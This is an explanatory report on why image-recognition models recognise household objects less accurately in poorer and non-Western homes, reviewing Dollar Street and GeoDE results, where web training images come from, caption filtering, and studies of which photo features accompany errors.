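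Whether the gap or the ratio matters more depends on the question. The gap is the number of extra mistakes per hundred photographs, which someone relying on the system would notice. By that measure, the larger network is plainly better for African users like those who contributed to GeoDE. The ratio shows whether one group still bears a disproportionate share of the remaining mistakes, but it becomes unstable when errors are very rare. Error rates of 0.1% and 0.3% also have a ratio of three, though hardly anyone would notice the difference.

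### Other models from 2025 and 2026

For the next version of SigLIP, Google changed the training method instead of using many times more data. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) added training tasks such as writing captions and filling in hidden parts of an image. They used 10 billion images, and a tenth of the image-text pairs came from non-English web pages. The new models beat the old ones on ImageNet at every size, but their income gaps on Dollar Street were about 28 to 33 points, only slightly smaller than before.

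Some newer models learn from images alone, with no captions or class names. One of them, Meta's DINOv2, had the smallest GeoDE gap of the 98 models in the 2023 comparison, at 2.5 points, although it is a mid-sized network. It did much worse on Dollar Street, where *DINOv2* (2023), the paper that introduced it, reports a 31.7% difference between high-income and low-income homes and a 25.7% drop from Europe to Africa.

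DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, has up to 7 billion adjustable numbers. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy was 23% lower in the low-income group than in the highest one. The relative difference between Europe and Africa was just over 14%, compared with just over 17% for DINOv2. This is the most encouraging recent result on Dollar Street. Only the fall from 17% to 14% is a fair comparison, because both figures come from the same paper. The new 23% isn't comparable with the older 31.7%, since the two papers give different regional figures for DINOv2 (25.7% and 17%) and so evidently measured or calculated something differently.

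The income groups also differ between studies. The DINOv2 figures use the protocol from *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022), which divides the logarithm of a household's income by three and rounds to the nearest whole number. With natural logarithms, the boundaries are about $90 and $1,800 a month. The low-income group is therefore much poorer than the "below $200" group in the Google DeepMind experiment, so the gaps from the two studies aren't interchangeable.

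The most recent income comparison dates from September 2026 and uses older kinds of model. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) proposes a way to predict how well a classifier will handle unfamiliar pictures before it is tested on them. The method runs the classifier on pairs of ImageNet images and measures how much its output differs within each pair. If the average squared difference is 0.2 for two images of the same class and 1.0 for images of different classes, the score is 1 − 0.2/1.0, or 0.8. A high score means the classifier responds more to what the object is than to incidental features of the picture.

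Mahbub and Biswas scored 27 ImageNet classifiers and compared the scores with accuracy on 1,600 Dollar Street images. The rank correlation was 0.94, so the scores put the classifiers in nearly the same order as their accuracy did. The correlation between the scores and the income gap was 0.75. Classifiers with higher scores were generally more accurate, but they tended to have larger gaps in percentage points because they gained more in richer homes. The correlations don't show how accurate any classifier was in poor or rich homes, and the paper does not give those accuracies.

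The relative gap behaved differently. If accuracy rises from 50% to 75% in richer homes and from 40% to 60% in poorer ones, the absolute gap grows from 10 points to 15, but the relative gap stays the same, because accuracy in the poorer homes is 20% lower both times. Mahbub and Biswas believe something like this happened, because the correlation between the score and the relative gap (−0.38) was not statistically significant. With 27 classifiers, though, that correlation is only just short of the usual threshold for significance. The relative gap may have narrowed somewhat in the better classifiers, but the sample was too small to be sure.

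The choice of homes also limits this result. Incomes in the 1,600-image set run only from $210 to $1,841 a month, which leaves out the poorest and richest quarters of Dollar Street. Other studies found the largest differences between those two groups. The result still suggests that better ImageNet classifiers favour better-off homes even in the middle of the range.

### Multimodal assistants

None of these results covers the multimodal assistants in use in 2026. No published test of the latest ones on household objects appears to separate results by income or region. The GPT-4V test by Greene and colleagues came close, but it covered four kinds of room, and the model is now several generations old.

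*AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) tested whether four vision-language models could work out where a photograph was taken. The models named the right city for 56.5% of pictures from a group of mainly Western countries and 37.4% of pictures from Africa. This 19-point difference is not an estimate of the gap for household objects, because recognising a city is a different skill from recognising a stove, as the Google DeepMind experiment showed.

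Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had a gap of 9.7 points between the Western group and Africa, while OpenAI's GPT-4o had a gap of 26.8. Yet on a sample of 100 pictures from the same benchmark, the two named the right city about equally often (64.3% and 63.3%). Two assistants of the same generation and similar overall accuracy can have very different gaps, so it is risky to infer one assistant's gap from another's or from its general ability.

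Applying SigLIP's 32-point gap to a current assistant would be just as risky. Many multimodal models use a network of this type to process images, so its weaknesses could carry over into their answers. But a language model then interprets the network's output, and it could correct some mistakes by reasoning from the rest of the scene. It could also obscure others with vague words, as GPT-4V did with "room". The size of the gap in today's assistants is unknown, and so is whether it has closed.

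## Where do the training images come from, and whose homes do they show?

Training on a hundred times more web images barely raised accuracy on images from the poorest homes, possibly because the extra training images show much the same places as the earlier ones.

Before a model can learn from a photograph of a kitchen, someone with a camera must take it and put it on a public website. Dataset builders must then find it, usually with search words or a program that copies web pages. Many datasets also need text with the picture, and that text must pass a filter.

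The losses at each step multiply. Suppose that people post photographs of 20% of kitchens in a rich country and 4% in a poor one. Half of the rich country's photographs and a quarter of the poor country's have English captions, and a filter then keeps 30% and 20% of the captioned photographs, respectively. Out of 1,000 kitchens in each country, 30 from the rich country and 2 from the poor one would reach the training data. This is a fifteenfold difference, though the rates differ by at most a factor of five at any one step. These rates are invented because nobody has followed individual photographs through the whole process, but researchers have measured several of the steps.

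### Who takes and posts the pictures?

Many of the older datasets drew on Flickr, a photo-sharing website. ImageNet's pictures came from Flickr and from search engines such as Google, while those in COCO, another widely used collection, came entirely from Flickr. Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023), in *Flickr Africa*, searched the site for every African country by name and analysed 1.5 million pictures that carried map coordinates. They also compared four African countries with European ones of similar population:

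| African country | Pictures found | With coordinates | European country | Pictures found | With coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 52,530 | 7,303 | Switzerland | 535,843 | 129,518 |
| Central African Republic | 19,901 | 2,954 | Finland | 522,637 | 119,901 |
| Lesotho | 43,282 | 5,121 | Slovenia | 371,584 | 86,630 |
| Djibouti | 36,029 | 5,179 | Cyprus | 371,504 | 77,826 |

Switzerland has 18 times as many pictures with coordinates as Sierra Leone, but only 10 times as many pictures overall, because Swiss pictures have coordinates more often (24% against 14%). A map that uses coordinates to show where a dataset's pictures come from may therefore understate Africa's share. The counts are rough because the search matched names rather than places. Of the pictures with coordinates returned by a search for "Chad", 55% came from the United States and 5% from Chad.

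Across African countries, the number of pictures with a known location rose with population (correlation 0.41), internet use (0.47) and the size of the economy (0.60). The result for the economy is the least certain, because its p-value of 0.16 is above the usual threshold for significance.

Many of the people who photograph Africa for Flickr don't live there. In a sample of 2,000 pictures from Sierra Leone, foreigners had taken about 2.7 times as many as locals, whereas locals had taken most of the pictures in a sample from Switzerland. In the full collections, foreigners outnumbered locals in both countries, by 4.3 to 1 in Sierra Leone and 1.4 to 1 in Switzerland. Photographers' locations come from their own profiles, so an emigrant visiting family would count as a foreigner.

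Few of these pictures show the inside of a home. Paid workers examined 16,000 of them and classed about 90% as public places and nearly 80% as outdoor scenes, with almost no difference between the African and European countries. Homes therefore make up a similarly small share of Flickr pictures from both groups of countries, but the European homes are far more numerous. If a tenth of each country's located pictures show private settings, Sierra Leone has about 730 such pictures and Switzerland has roughly 13,000. Foreigners probably took most of the ones from Sierra Leone.

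Naggita and colleagues also matched the pictures to estimates of local wealth within each country. In most African countries, the largest share came from areas with middle-level wealth and the smallest from the poorest areas. Madagascar was an exception, with many pictures from poor areas along the main roads near national parks, but pictures that tourists take from these roads are unlikely to show household objects such as stoves.

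### Country shares in the standard datasets

Two years before the Facebook test, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues at Google estimated which countries the pictures in two standard datasets came from (*No Classification without Representation*, 2017). The datasets were ImageNet and Open Images, a collection of about 9 million pictures that their owners had licensed for reuse. The researchers inferred each picture's country from the accompanying text and from information about its web address.

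About 45% of the ImageNet pictures with a known location came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. In Open Images, the United States supplied 32%, and the six best-represented countries, all in North America and Europe, together supplied 60%. China supplied 1% and India 2%, although more than a third of the world's people lived in those two countries.

Only about 2 million of the Open Images pictures could be located, and an even smaller proportion of ImageNet's. The located pictures may not be typical, but they would have to be very unusual to change the conclusion. For India's share of Open Images to match its share of the world's population (about 18%), more than a fifth of the unlocated pictures would have to be Indian, roughly eleven times the proportion among located ones.

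Shankar and colleagues then asked workers in Hyderabad to find web pictures of given classes from their own communities. An ImageNet classifier tended to label the bridegrooms in these pictures "chain mail". For some classes, such as "infielder", a baseball position, the workers struggled to find any picture from their communities. Bridegrooms are not household objects, but the example shows how training data can include a class yet contain almost no pictures of one community's version of it.

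In 2019, DeVries and colleagues mapped where the pictures in ImageNet, Open Images and COCO were taken and compared the results with a map of world population. All three datasets had far too few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia for the number of people living there. The maps cover only pictures that could be traced to Flickr, so the ImageNet map leaves out pictures from other websites. The three maps are also not independent evidence, because they all partly reflect who used Flickr.

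Researchers still use image collections drawn from Flickr. *X Marks the Spot* (Wei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on guessing where a photograph was taken, gives continental shares for two of them. North America and Europe supply 77% of the 4.1 million pictures in MP16-Pro and 81% of the 44 million in YFCC-44M. Africa, home to nearly a fifth of humanity, supplies less than 2% of either. Both collections are subsets of an older Flickr collection that its creators described in 2016, so even these recent figures don't cover what people with cheap smartphones have posted since.

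### English as the language of collection

ImageNet's builders started from English nouns in WordNet and searched for matching pictures. A photograph that a family in Lucknow tags only as "chulha", Hindi for a clay stove, would not turn up in a search for "stove". DeVries and colleagues point out that some household items have no English name and other languages may divide objects into classes differently.

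Even an exact translation of a search term can bring up different pictures. The researchers searched Flickr for English nouns and their Hindi translations and printed samples of the results side by side. The pictures differed, much as an Indian wedding looks different from an American one. The comparison is only an illustration, because the researchers chose the samples, counted nothing and didn't train a model on the Hindi results. It shows that English searches miss some images, but doesn't measure how much this reduces recognition accuracy.

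In the African Flickr data, a country's official language had no clear relationship with the number of located pictures, even though the searches used English country names. But if foreigners took most of the pictures, the local language would have had little effect on the tags. We therefore can't infer much from this result about pictures that African families take and caption themselves.

CLIP's builders also used English, on a much larger scale. They gathered image-text pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 search queries, taking at most 20,000 pairs per query, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). The cap limits how far common words can outnumber rare ones, but it doesn't balance which homes appear in the pictures for each word. If 1% of the pictures that match "stove" show clay hearths, a full set of 20,000 would contain about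 200 of them.

### Which captions survive filtering

Builders of the largest public datasets mostly skip the search words and start from Common Crawl, an archive of copied web pages. They collect every image that has alt text, the description that screen readers read aloud to blind visitors. Many images drop out here, whatever they show. On the home pages of the million most popular websites, 22.1% of images have no alt text, and 10.9% of those that have it carry something useless such as "blank". These figures appear in a study of what happens next, by Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*

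The next step is usually a filter based on CLIP itself. A program computes the similarity between each image and its text and discards the pair if the score is too low. The cut-off was 0.28 for the English part of LAION's largest dataset. DataComp kept the top 30% of a pool of 12.8 billion pairs. Such a filter removes a lot of rubbish, including captions written only to attract search engines. But it also removes any picture that CLIP fails to connect with its caption, even if the caption is accurate.

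Hong and colleagues compared DataComp's pool of image-text pairs before and after filtering. The filter was more likely to keep pairs related to Western countries than pairs related to non-Western ones. It also removed a larger proportion of the pairs related to some groups that were already scarce in the pool, which the researchers call exclusion amplification. It kept pairs from stock-photo sites and from American and British news sites much more often than average.

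Language accounts for part of this. Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) report in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* that image-caption pairs in English make up about a third of a raw web crawl but a majority of popular filtered datasets. When they translated every caption into English before filtering, pairs originally in other languages became the majority of the highest-scoring ones. Many of these pictures had evidently been filtered out because of the language of their captions.

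Household income probably affects filtering too, though no one has measured the effect. Nwatu and colleagues found that CLIP gives photographs from the poorest homes lower similarity scores with their own labels, so a filter with a fixed cut-off would tend to discard more of them. Dataset builders might not notice, because they choose filters largely by how well the resulting model does on benchmarks such as ImageNet, which contains many American pictures.

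However, filtering can't fully explain the income gap. The gap stayed wide in the Google DeepMind experiment, which didn't use the usual filters.

### Finding the country in the caption

Basu, Bahl and colleagues published the most detailed profile of these web-scale datasets, *Where Do Images Come From?*, in February 2026. They studied the English part of Re-LAION (a cleaned-up version of LAION's dataset), DataComp-1B and Google's Conceptual Captions 12M. For each of 20 common subjects, including houses, kitchens, toilets, cars and beaches, they sampled up to a million image-caption pairs from each dataset.

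Place names are hard for a computer to interpret because "Buffalo" may be an animal, and there is a Cambridge in both England and Massachusetts. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to first pick out any place name in the caption, such as "Calgary" in "Kitchen Countertop Suppliers Calgary". A program then looked up the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a database of places, and the model used them to choose a country. On 5,000 captions that the researchers had labelled by hand, 91% of the countries it gave were right, and it found 93% of those it should have found. A separate classifier removed pictures that didn't show the subject.

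The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the located pairs across the three datasets. In Re-LAION, 15 countries supplied 77%. These are the continental shares for Re-LAION's English captions, in percent:

| Subject | North America | Europe | Asia | Oceania | Africa | South America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 | 42.8 | 30.8 | 16.7 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
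| Kitchen | 57.2 | 25.8 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Toilet | 35.5 | 30.5 | 26.2 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Bedroom | 40.0 | 36.1 | 16.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Living room | 48.9 | 25.9 | 19.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| House | 22.0 | 60.8 | 9.9 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 0.5 |

Africa and South America account for an even smaller share of the images of rooms than of images of the average subject. The sample contained 30,818 images of kitchens from the United States and 144 from Morocco. That is more than 200 times as many from the United States, whose population is about nine times as large.

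Basu and colleagues compared each country's share of the pictures of houses with its share of the world's households. They called a country under-represented if its share of the pictures was less than two thirds of its share of households, and over-represented if it was at least one and a half times as large. A country with 3% of the world's households would be under-represented below 2% of the pictures and over-represented from 4.5%. In Re-LAION, 47.5% of countries were under-represented and 14.5% were over-represented.

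The number of pictures from a country correlated strongly with its total gross domestic product (0.84 in Re-LAION), but the correlation with GDP per person was only 0.22. The researchers conclude that wealthier countries appear more often, but the number of pictures is much more closely related to the size of a country's whole economy, which is large in India as well as in the United States, than to how well its people live. For houses, even the correlation with total GDP was weak, at 0.28.

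The same method gives the best available measure of how collecting images with English captions affects where they come from. South America supplied 1.6% of the located pairs with English captions in Re-LAION and 26.4% of those with Spanish captions. Asia's share was 70% for Japanese captions and 93% for Hindi. Africa gained almost nothing, with a share between 1.0% and 3.8% in the four other languages studied (Spanish, Greek, Hindi and Japanese). None of these languages is widely spoken in Africa, so the effect of adding Swahili or Hausa captions is unknown.

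More pictures from a country don't necessarily mean more variety. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a collection effectively contains. They computed the similarity of every pair of pictures, arranged the results in a table and divided it by the number of pictures. From the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to one, the score is

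$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The score for variety is 1 for a hundred identical pictures and 2 for fifty copies each of two completely different pictures. In Re-LAION, pictures of kitchens and of bedrooms each averaged 4.6 across countries, the lowest of the 20 subjects, while shops averaged about 16. But the score relies on CLIP to judge how similar the pictures are, and CLIP may miss differences between homes that it describes badly.

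The profile's main weakness is that 55% of Re-LAION's captions name no place, and the share is 83% for kitchens and 88% for toilets. The table's kitchen row is therefore based on about one caption in six, and captions that name a place often come from someone selling or renting something there. Stock photographs with captions like "Kitchen and dining space" could come from a different mix of countries. Knowing the country also isn't enough to determine a household's income, since the 144 Moroccan kitchens could belong to villas, hotels or farmhouses.

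### "White, western and middle-class"

Bennett and Keyes used the phrase "white, western and middle-class" in writing about disability and AI. The phrase contains three claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

"Western" has the most support. North America and Europe have about a sixth of the world's people but supply between two thirds and three quarters of the located pairs in the three web-scale datasets. "North American and European" describes the data better, though, because "Western" is a little loose. Japan is rich and not usually called Western, while South America, which many people would count as partly Western, has the smallest share of any inhabited continent.

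Whether "middle-class" is accurate depends on whose middle class is meant. In most Dollar Street tests, accuracy keeps rising up to the richest group, which includes many families who would be middle-class in the United States. According to Gapminder, a family of two adults and two children reaches the richest quarter by consuming about $4,200 worth of goods a month. No one has measured household income for the training images. The only evidence is about national economies and the wealth of the surrounding area, which isn't enough to determine what a particular family earns.

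The object-recognition studies report Dollar Street and GeoDE results by income, country or region, never by the householder's race. The closest attempt is the comparison of American Airbnb photographs, which used census data on whole counties, not data on individual hosts. Race could matter within a country, but it isn't needed to produce a gap, because in 2019 accuracy rose with income even when only Indian homes were compared.

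There is evidence about race in neighbouring fields. Earlier work that Naggita and colleagues cite found that the people in COCO's pictures are mostly lighter-skinned and male. Nguyen and colleagues cite a finding that datasets for language research align mainly with Western and white populations. The first result concerns people rather than their belongings, and the second concerns text, so neither is direct evidence about race in images of household objects.

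The phrase could also refer to the people who build and label the datasets, about whom even less is known. ImageNet, COCO, Open Images and CLIP's training data all came from American universities or companies, while LAION is a German non-profit. "Western" therefore fits the institutions, but we can't infer the race or class of their staff from where they are based. All the people who judged images in the 2019 Facebook test lived in the United States. DeVries and colleagues thought this had very little effect, but they based this on looking at examples and did not repeat the test with judges from elsewhere.

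## Why does a familiar kind of object go unrecognised?

A shortage of training images from poor homes matters because toothbrushes, stoves and roofs don't look the same everywhere. A network that has learned what they look like in one set of homes can fail to recognise them in another.

### What a network learns about a toothbrush

Training encourages a model to use any visible feature that helps predict the label, including the object's surroundings. If most pictures labelled "toothbrush" show bristles on a plastic handle beside a white basin, then the bristles, the plastic and the basin all help the model predict that label. The label applies to the whole picture and doesn't indicate which part is the toothbrush.

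Take a toy network with two classes, "toothbrush" and "pen". Visible bristles add 2 points to the toothbrush score and a basin adds 1.5, while a long, thin handle adds 2 points to the pen score. The softmax then gives these probabilities for the same toothbrush in three photographs:

| Photograph | Toothbrush score | Pen score | Probability of "toothbrush" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside a basin | 3.5 | 2 | 82% |
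| Hanging on a mud wall | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| On the same wall in dim light (bristles add only 0.8) | 0.8 | 2 | 23% |

The same principle applies to real networks, although they don't store neat entries for bristles and basins. The basin was a useful clue in training, but it is missing from a home without a bathroom. A brush made of another material could also lose the points for bristles.

DeVries and colleagues reached their two explanations, appearance and surroundings, by looking at examples, and did not test either one separately.

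Climate and custom, as well as income, can affect how an object looks. Buettner, Malakouti and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition*, mention thatched roofs, bamboo cutlery and Japanese bathtubs, which are short, deep and square. Nwatu and colleagues suggest that objects in poor homes also vary because families improvise and own fewer standardised products. They found that pictures of toilets, backyards, beds and floors from poor homes in Nigeria, Colombia and India tended to resemble one another but not those from rich homes. This comparison, like their measure of variety, relies on CLIP's own descriptions of the pictures.

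### Trained in one place, tested in another

If unfamiliarity is the problem, a network trained on Asian pictures should struggle with American ones too. Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023), in *GeoNet*, tested this with Flickr pictures of 600 classes, including animals and outdoor objects as well as household goods. They trained one ResNet-50 (a 50-layer classifier) on pictures from the United States and another on pictures from Asia. These are the shares of first guesses that were right:

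| Training pictures | American test pictures | Asian test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 56.4% | 37.0% |
| Asia | 40.4% | 60.4% |

Each network did about 20 points worse on the other region's pictures. The Asian network got 60.4% of the Asian pictures right with fewer than half as many training images as the American network, so those pictures weren't simply harder.

Kalluri and colleagues describe three ways in which two regions' pictures can differ. Write $y$ for the class, $f$ for the object in the foreground and $b$ for the background. The probability of a picture and its class occurring together is then

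$$P(b, f, y) = P(b \mid y)\, P(f \mid y)\, P(y)$$

The first term covers the settings in which a class appears, and a change in it is called a context shift. The second covers what the object looks like, and a change in it is called a design shift. The third is how common the class is. For example, baseball stadiums are common in American pictures, while monasteries are common in Asian ones.

The formula assumes that, within a class, an object's appearance is unrelated to its setting. This assumption is convenient but doubtful for homes, since a family that cooks outdoors is also likely to own a different kind of stove.

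To remove most of the effect of the third term, the researchers cut the data to about 200–300 images per class and dropped about a quarter of the classes, which had too few images. The American network's gap fell from 19.4 to 15.4 points, about four fifths of its original size. This suggests that the remaining gap comes from design and context, although photography habits could also differ between the regions.

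The pattern across classes fits that explanation. Accuracy fell least for food, which includes bottled water and ice cream, and fell much more for groups that include candles, brooms and sewing machines. The researchers also mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the network's output. In a picture of an Asian kitchen, the American network relied on the background and labelled the picture "art studio". In another picture, it relied on the right object, an oil lamp, but labelled it a bouquet. These are only individual examples, but they show that a network can fail because of the setting or because of the object itself.

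### Sixteen ways to differ from a typical photograph

*GeoNet* has no data on household income. Gustafson, Richards and colleagues compared photographs by income in *Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, the peer-reviewed version of their 2023 paper. They had people record how each of about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs differed from typical examples.

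A picture on its own gives no standard for calling it "dark" or "oddly shaped". The researchers therefore gave each class three prototypes, which were the photographs that a ResNet-50 named correctly with the most confidence. (They picked prototypes by hand where the network had named none correctly.) Twelve annotators in Indonesia compared every photograph with its class's prototypes and ticked all the factors that set it apart. They had sixteen to choose from:

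- **The object:** its colour, pattern, texture, shape, pose, or subcategory (a different type or breed).
- **The view:** the object is larger or smaller in the frame, only partly in it, or behind another object or a person.
- **The scene and picture:** a different background, other objects present, brighter or darker lighting, or a different style of image.

The list and method come from *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022), which applied them to ImageNet. To check the list, the researchers also asked annotators to summarise each difference in one word. Each of the 20 most common words, such as "close-up" and "grass", fitted one of the sixteen factors.

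Annotators ticked an average of 3.2 factors per Dollar Street photograph, most often pose, background and pattern. Most factors were about equally common at all incomes, but annotators ticked texture for 10.2% of low-income images, 4.2% of medium-income ones and 2.0% of high-income ones. They also ticked it for 7.8% of images from Africa and 2% of those from Europe.

Because a network selected the prototypes, its bias affects these figures. If the ResNet-50 was most confident about toothbrushes beside basins, all three prototypes may show basins, and annotators would then tick "background" for a toothbrush on a mud wall. If all three prototypes came from homes without bathrooms, annotators would instead tick "background" for the toothbrush beside a basin. The factors therefore record how images differ from those one network classified most confidently, rather than from what is normal for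 most families.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues report that 115 models more accurate than the ResNet-50 correctly classified 99.4% of its ImageNet prototypes on average, so the choice of prototypes wasn't peculiar to one network. But those models could share a bias if they learned from similar pictures, and their agreement on ImageNet doesn't show that they would agree on Dollar Street.

### Roofs and pens

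Gustafson and colleagues also used the ticks to measure how much each class changes with income. For each income group, they calculated the share of a class's ticks that went to each of the sixteen factors, then calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between the groups. The distance is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they diverge.

Roofs differed most between low and high incomes, mainly in subcategory, pose and size in the frame. Ceilings, nappies, radios and floors came next. Pens hardly differed between medium and high incomes, or between Europe and Africa, and phones were similarly uniform. Roofs probably vary more than pens because people build roofs from whatever is local and affordable, whereas factories ship much the same pens all over the world.

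Object classes that varied more with income also had larger accuracy gaps between income groups. Accuracy fell three times as much in the quarter of classes that varied most as in the quarter that varied least. The pattern across regions was similar but weaker.

The ten classes with the widest accuracy gaps between income groups included dish racks, kitchen sinks, showers and toilet paper. The worst of these gaps exceeded 50 points.

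### Which differences go with mistakes?

CLIP's top-5 accuracy was 92.6% for high-income homes, 83.4% for medium-income homes and 66.9% for low-income homes. The 25.7% drop that the paper reports is therefore in percentage points. To find out which factors went with the mistakes, the researchers calculated an error ratio for each one:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{P(\text{factor} \mid \text{error}) - P(\text{factor})}{P(\text{factor})}$$

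Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 photographs wrong. Annotators ticked "texture" for 100 of the 1,000 photographs (10%), and 60 of the 200 errors have that tick (30%). The error ratio is (30 − 10)/10 = 2, so texture is three times as common among the errors as among all the photographs. The model gets 60% of the photographs with that tick wrong, which is three times its overall error rate of 20%. A ratio of 0 means no association, and −1 means that the factor never appears among the errors.

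*ImageNet-X* omits the subtraction, so the same example would score 3 and a neutral factor would score 1. Gustafson and colleagues describe a score of 2 as "2x more likely", which understates what their formula gives.

These are the main factors associated with CLIP's errors:

| Photographs | Factors and error ratios |
|---|---|
| All | texture 0.88, hidden by another object 0.76, small in the frame 0.73 |
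| Low income | texture 1.7, hidden by another object 1.2, dark lighting 0.9 |
| High income | small in the frame 2.8 |
| Africa | texture 1.6, hidden by another object 0.9, dark lighting 0.8 |
| Europe | small in the frame 2.8, several objects 0.7 |

CLIP made relatively few mistakes in rich homes, and these were mostly associated with objects that took up little of the picture. In poor homes, its drop in performance was most closely tied to texture, occlusion (something blocking the view) and dark lighting. The paper does not examine why these factors occur together in poor homes, but small rooms, crowded shelves and weak or missing electric light are plausible reasons.

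Texture's score of 1.7 makes it look more important than it is. The paper doesn't make clear whether the baseline is texture's share of low-income images (10.2%) or of all images (about 5%). A rough calculation favours the second, because the first would put the score for all photographs at around 1.7 instead of 0.88. With the second baseline, annotators would have ticked texture for about 13% of CLIP's low-income errors, only slightly more than its 10.2% share of low-income images. Most of the 1.7 would then reflect that unusual surfaces are more common in poor homes. Even with the first baseline, texture would appear in only 28% of the errors.

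The formula also favours rare factors over common ones. If annotators ticked "background" for 60% of images, its score could be at most (100 − 60)/60, or 0.67, even if every error had that tick. A factor ticked for 5% of images could score as high as 19. The low ranking of background therefore isn't evidence that settings matter less than surfaces.

When classes were scored individually, background was the leading factor in errors on African bathrooms and showers, and on living rooms in low-income homes. Texture stood out for toilet paper in low-income homes, with a score of 3.3, and shape for shaving in Africa, with a score of 5.8.

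The class scores are based on far fewer photographs and can be unstable. For instance, texture scored 7.2 for sofas in African homes but wasn't among the top three factors for sofas in low-income homes, even though many of the African homes are poor.

These scores show only associations, and the paper states that this kind of analysis is not causal. A dark photograph of a home-made stove behind a pile of pots would be ticked for several factors at once, and the tally can't show which of them led to the wrong answer. To establish a cause, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, for example by photographing the same toothbrush beside a basin and against a mud wall, or by brightening a dark picture and testing it again.

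The other architectures in the study had weaknesses similar to CLIP's, with texture, occlusion and shape consistently among the leading factors. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had found much the same on ImageNet, where texture, subcategory and occlusion were associated with the mistakes of many kinds of model. Part of the income gap may therefore come from general weaknesses that photographs from poor homes expose more often.

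### Resolution, class size and disputed labels

Blurry photographs could also explain the gap, even if the objects themselves did not differ. Gustafson and colleagues compared accuracy with each image's dots per inch and found almost no relationship, with correlations between −0.035 and −0.003 across six models. This result rules out little more than a difference in nominal resolution, because an image with many dots per inch can still be blurred or grainy.

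Another possibility is that the classes common in poor homes had fewer training images. For five models trained or fine-tuned on the larger ImageNet collection, the correlation between the number of training images in a class and accuracy on that class was between 0.10 and 0.22, which accounts for at most about 5% of the variation in accuracy. The test could not include CLIP because its training data is private.

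The number of images per class doesn't measure how varied the homes in them are. A class with 1,000 images of toothbrushes would look well supplied even if every toothbrush was beside a basin. The result therefore doesn't rule out a shortage of training images from poor homes, which remains a likely reason why a mud wall or a woven surface is unfamiliar to a model.

The labels could be at fault too. Dollar Street's labels came from the households, and people in different regions may use a word differently. The Indonesian annotators disagreed with the label of 2,476 photographs, or 18.1% of those they examined. For a second opinion on these, the researchers collected 12,507 judgements from 79 annotators in six countries. (The appendix lists only 44 people in five countries: India, Nigeria, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States.)

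Annotators from a photograph's own region rejected its label 49.1% of the time, compared with 46.8% for annotators from elsewhere. If regional differences in meaning had caused the disputes, annotators from the photograph's region should have rejected its label less often. Gustafson and colleagues conclude that regional perceptions were not a significant source of variation.

That conclusion is reasonable for broad regions, but the check was coarse. It counted an annotator in Nigeria as local for a photograph from Malawi, and it did not match annotators to a household's income. The second group also saw only the photographs that the Indonesian annotators had disputed.

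Labels can be wrong even when regions agree. Annotators rejected the label in nearly half of the second-round judgements, which suggests that many people would dispute the labels on roughly 9% of all the photographs. The rejection rate was 88.4% for disputed pictures of toilet paper and 79.3% for toothbrushes, but only 10% for medication. Annotators called some of the objects labelled as toothbrushes a stick or a branch. A stick and a plastic brush may share a purpose but no visible features, which is why *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) classifies objects by use.

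### Training against texture

If relying on texture is a weakness, training a network to depend on it less should help. Gustafson and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one that Robert Geirhos and colleagues had trained to rely less on texture. The basic technique repaints training pictures in the styles of various paintings, so that an object keeps its outline but its surface no longer helps predict the label.

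| Top-5 accuracy | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Trained against texture | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 32.2% | 33.0% | 0.8 |
| Texture ticked, low income | 25.2% | 29.3% | 4.1 |
| Texture ticked, Africa | 18.6% | 21.6% | 3.0 |
| Texture ticked, Asia | 24.4% | 25.0% | 0.6 |

Accuracy is low throughout because both networks learned from the smaller ImageNet set of about a million images. The comparison also covers only about half of the Dollar Street classes.

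The gain was largest on the low-income photographs, but it would do little to narrow the income gap. If about a tenth of low-income images are marked for texture, a gain of 4.1 points on those images would raise overall low-income accuracy by only about 0.4 points. The comparison has no separate results for rich homes, so we can't tell whether the gap narrowed.

The sample is also small. The paper reports 3,842 low-income images in Dollar Street, of which about 390 would have the tick, and the missing classes reduce that further. A gain of 4.1 points is therefore at most about 16 photographs. With only one network of each kind, some of that gain may be due to chance.

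Later work also casts doubt on the idea behind the remedy. Geirhos and colleagues had shown networks and people pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The networks tended to identify the object by texture, and the people by shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) traced the networks' tendency to several aspects of training, and found that architectures with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally less biased towards texture.

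Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the test was flawed. The supposed texture also contained colours and bits of outline, and it covered the background as well as the object, which made it a stronger signal than shape. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

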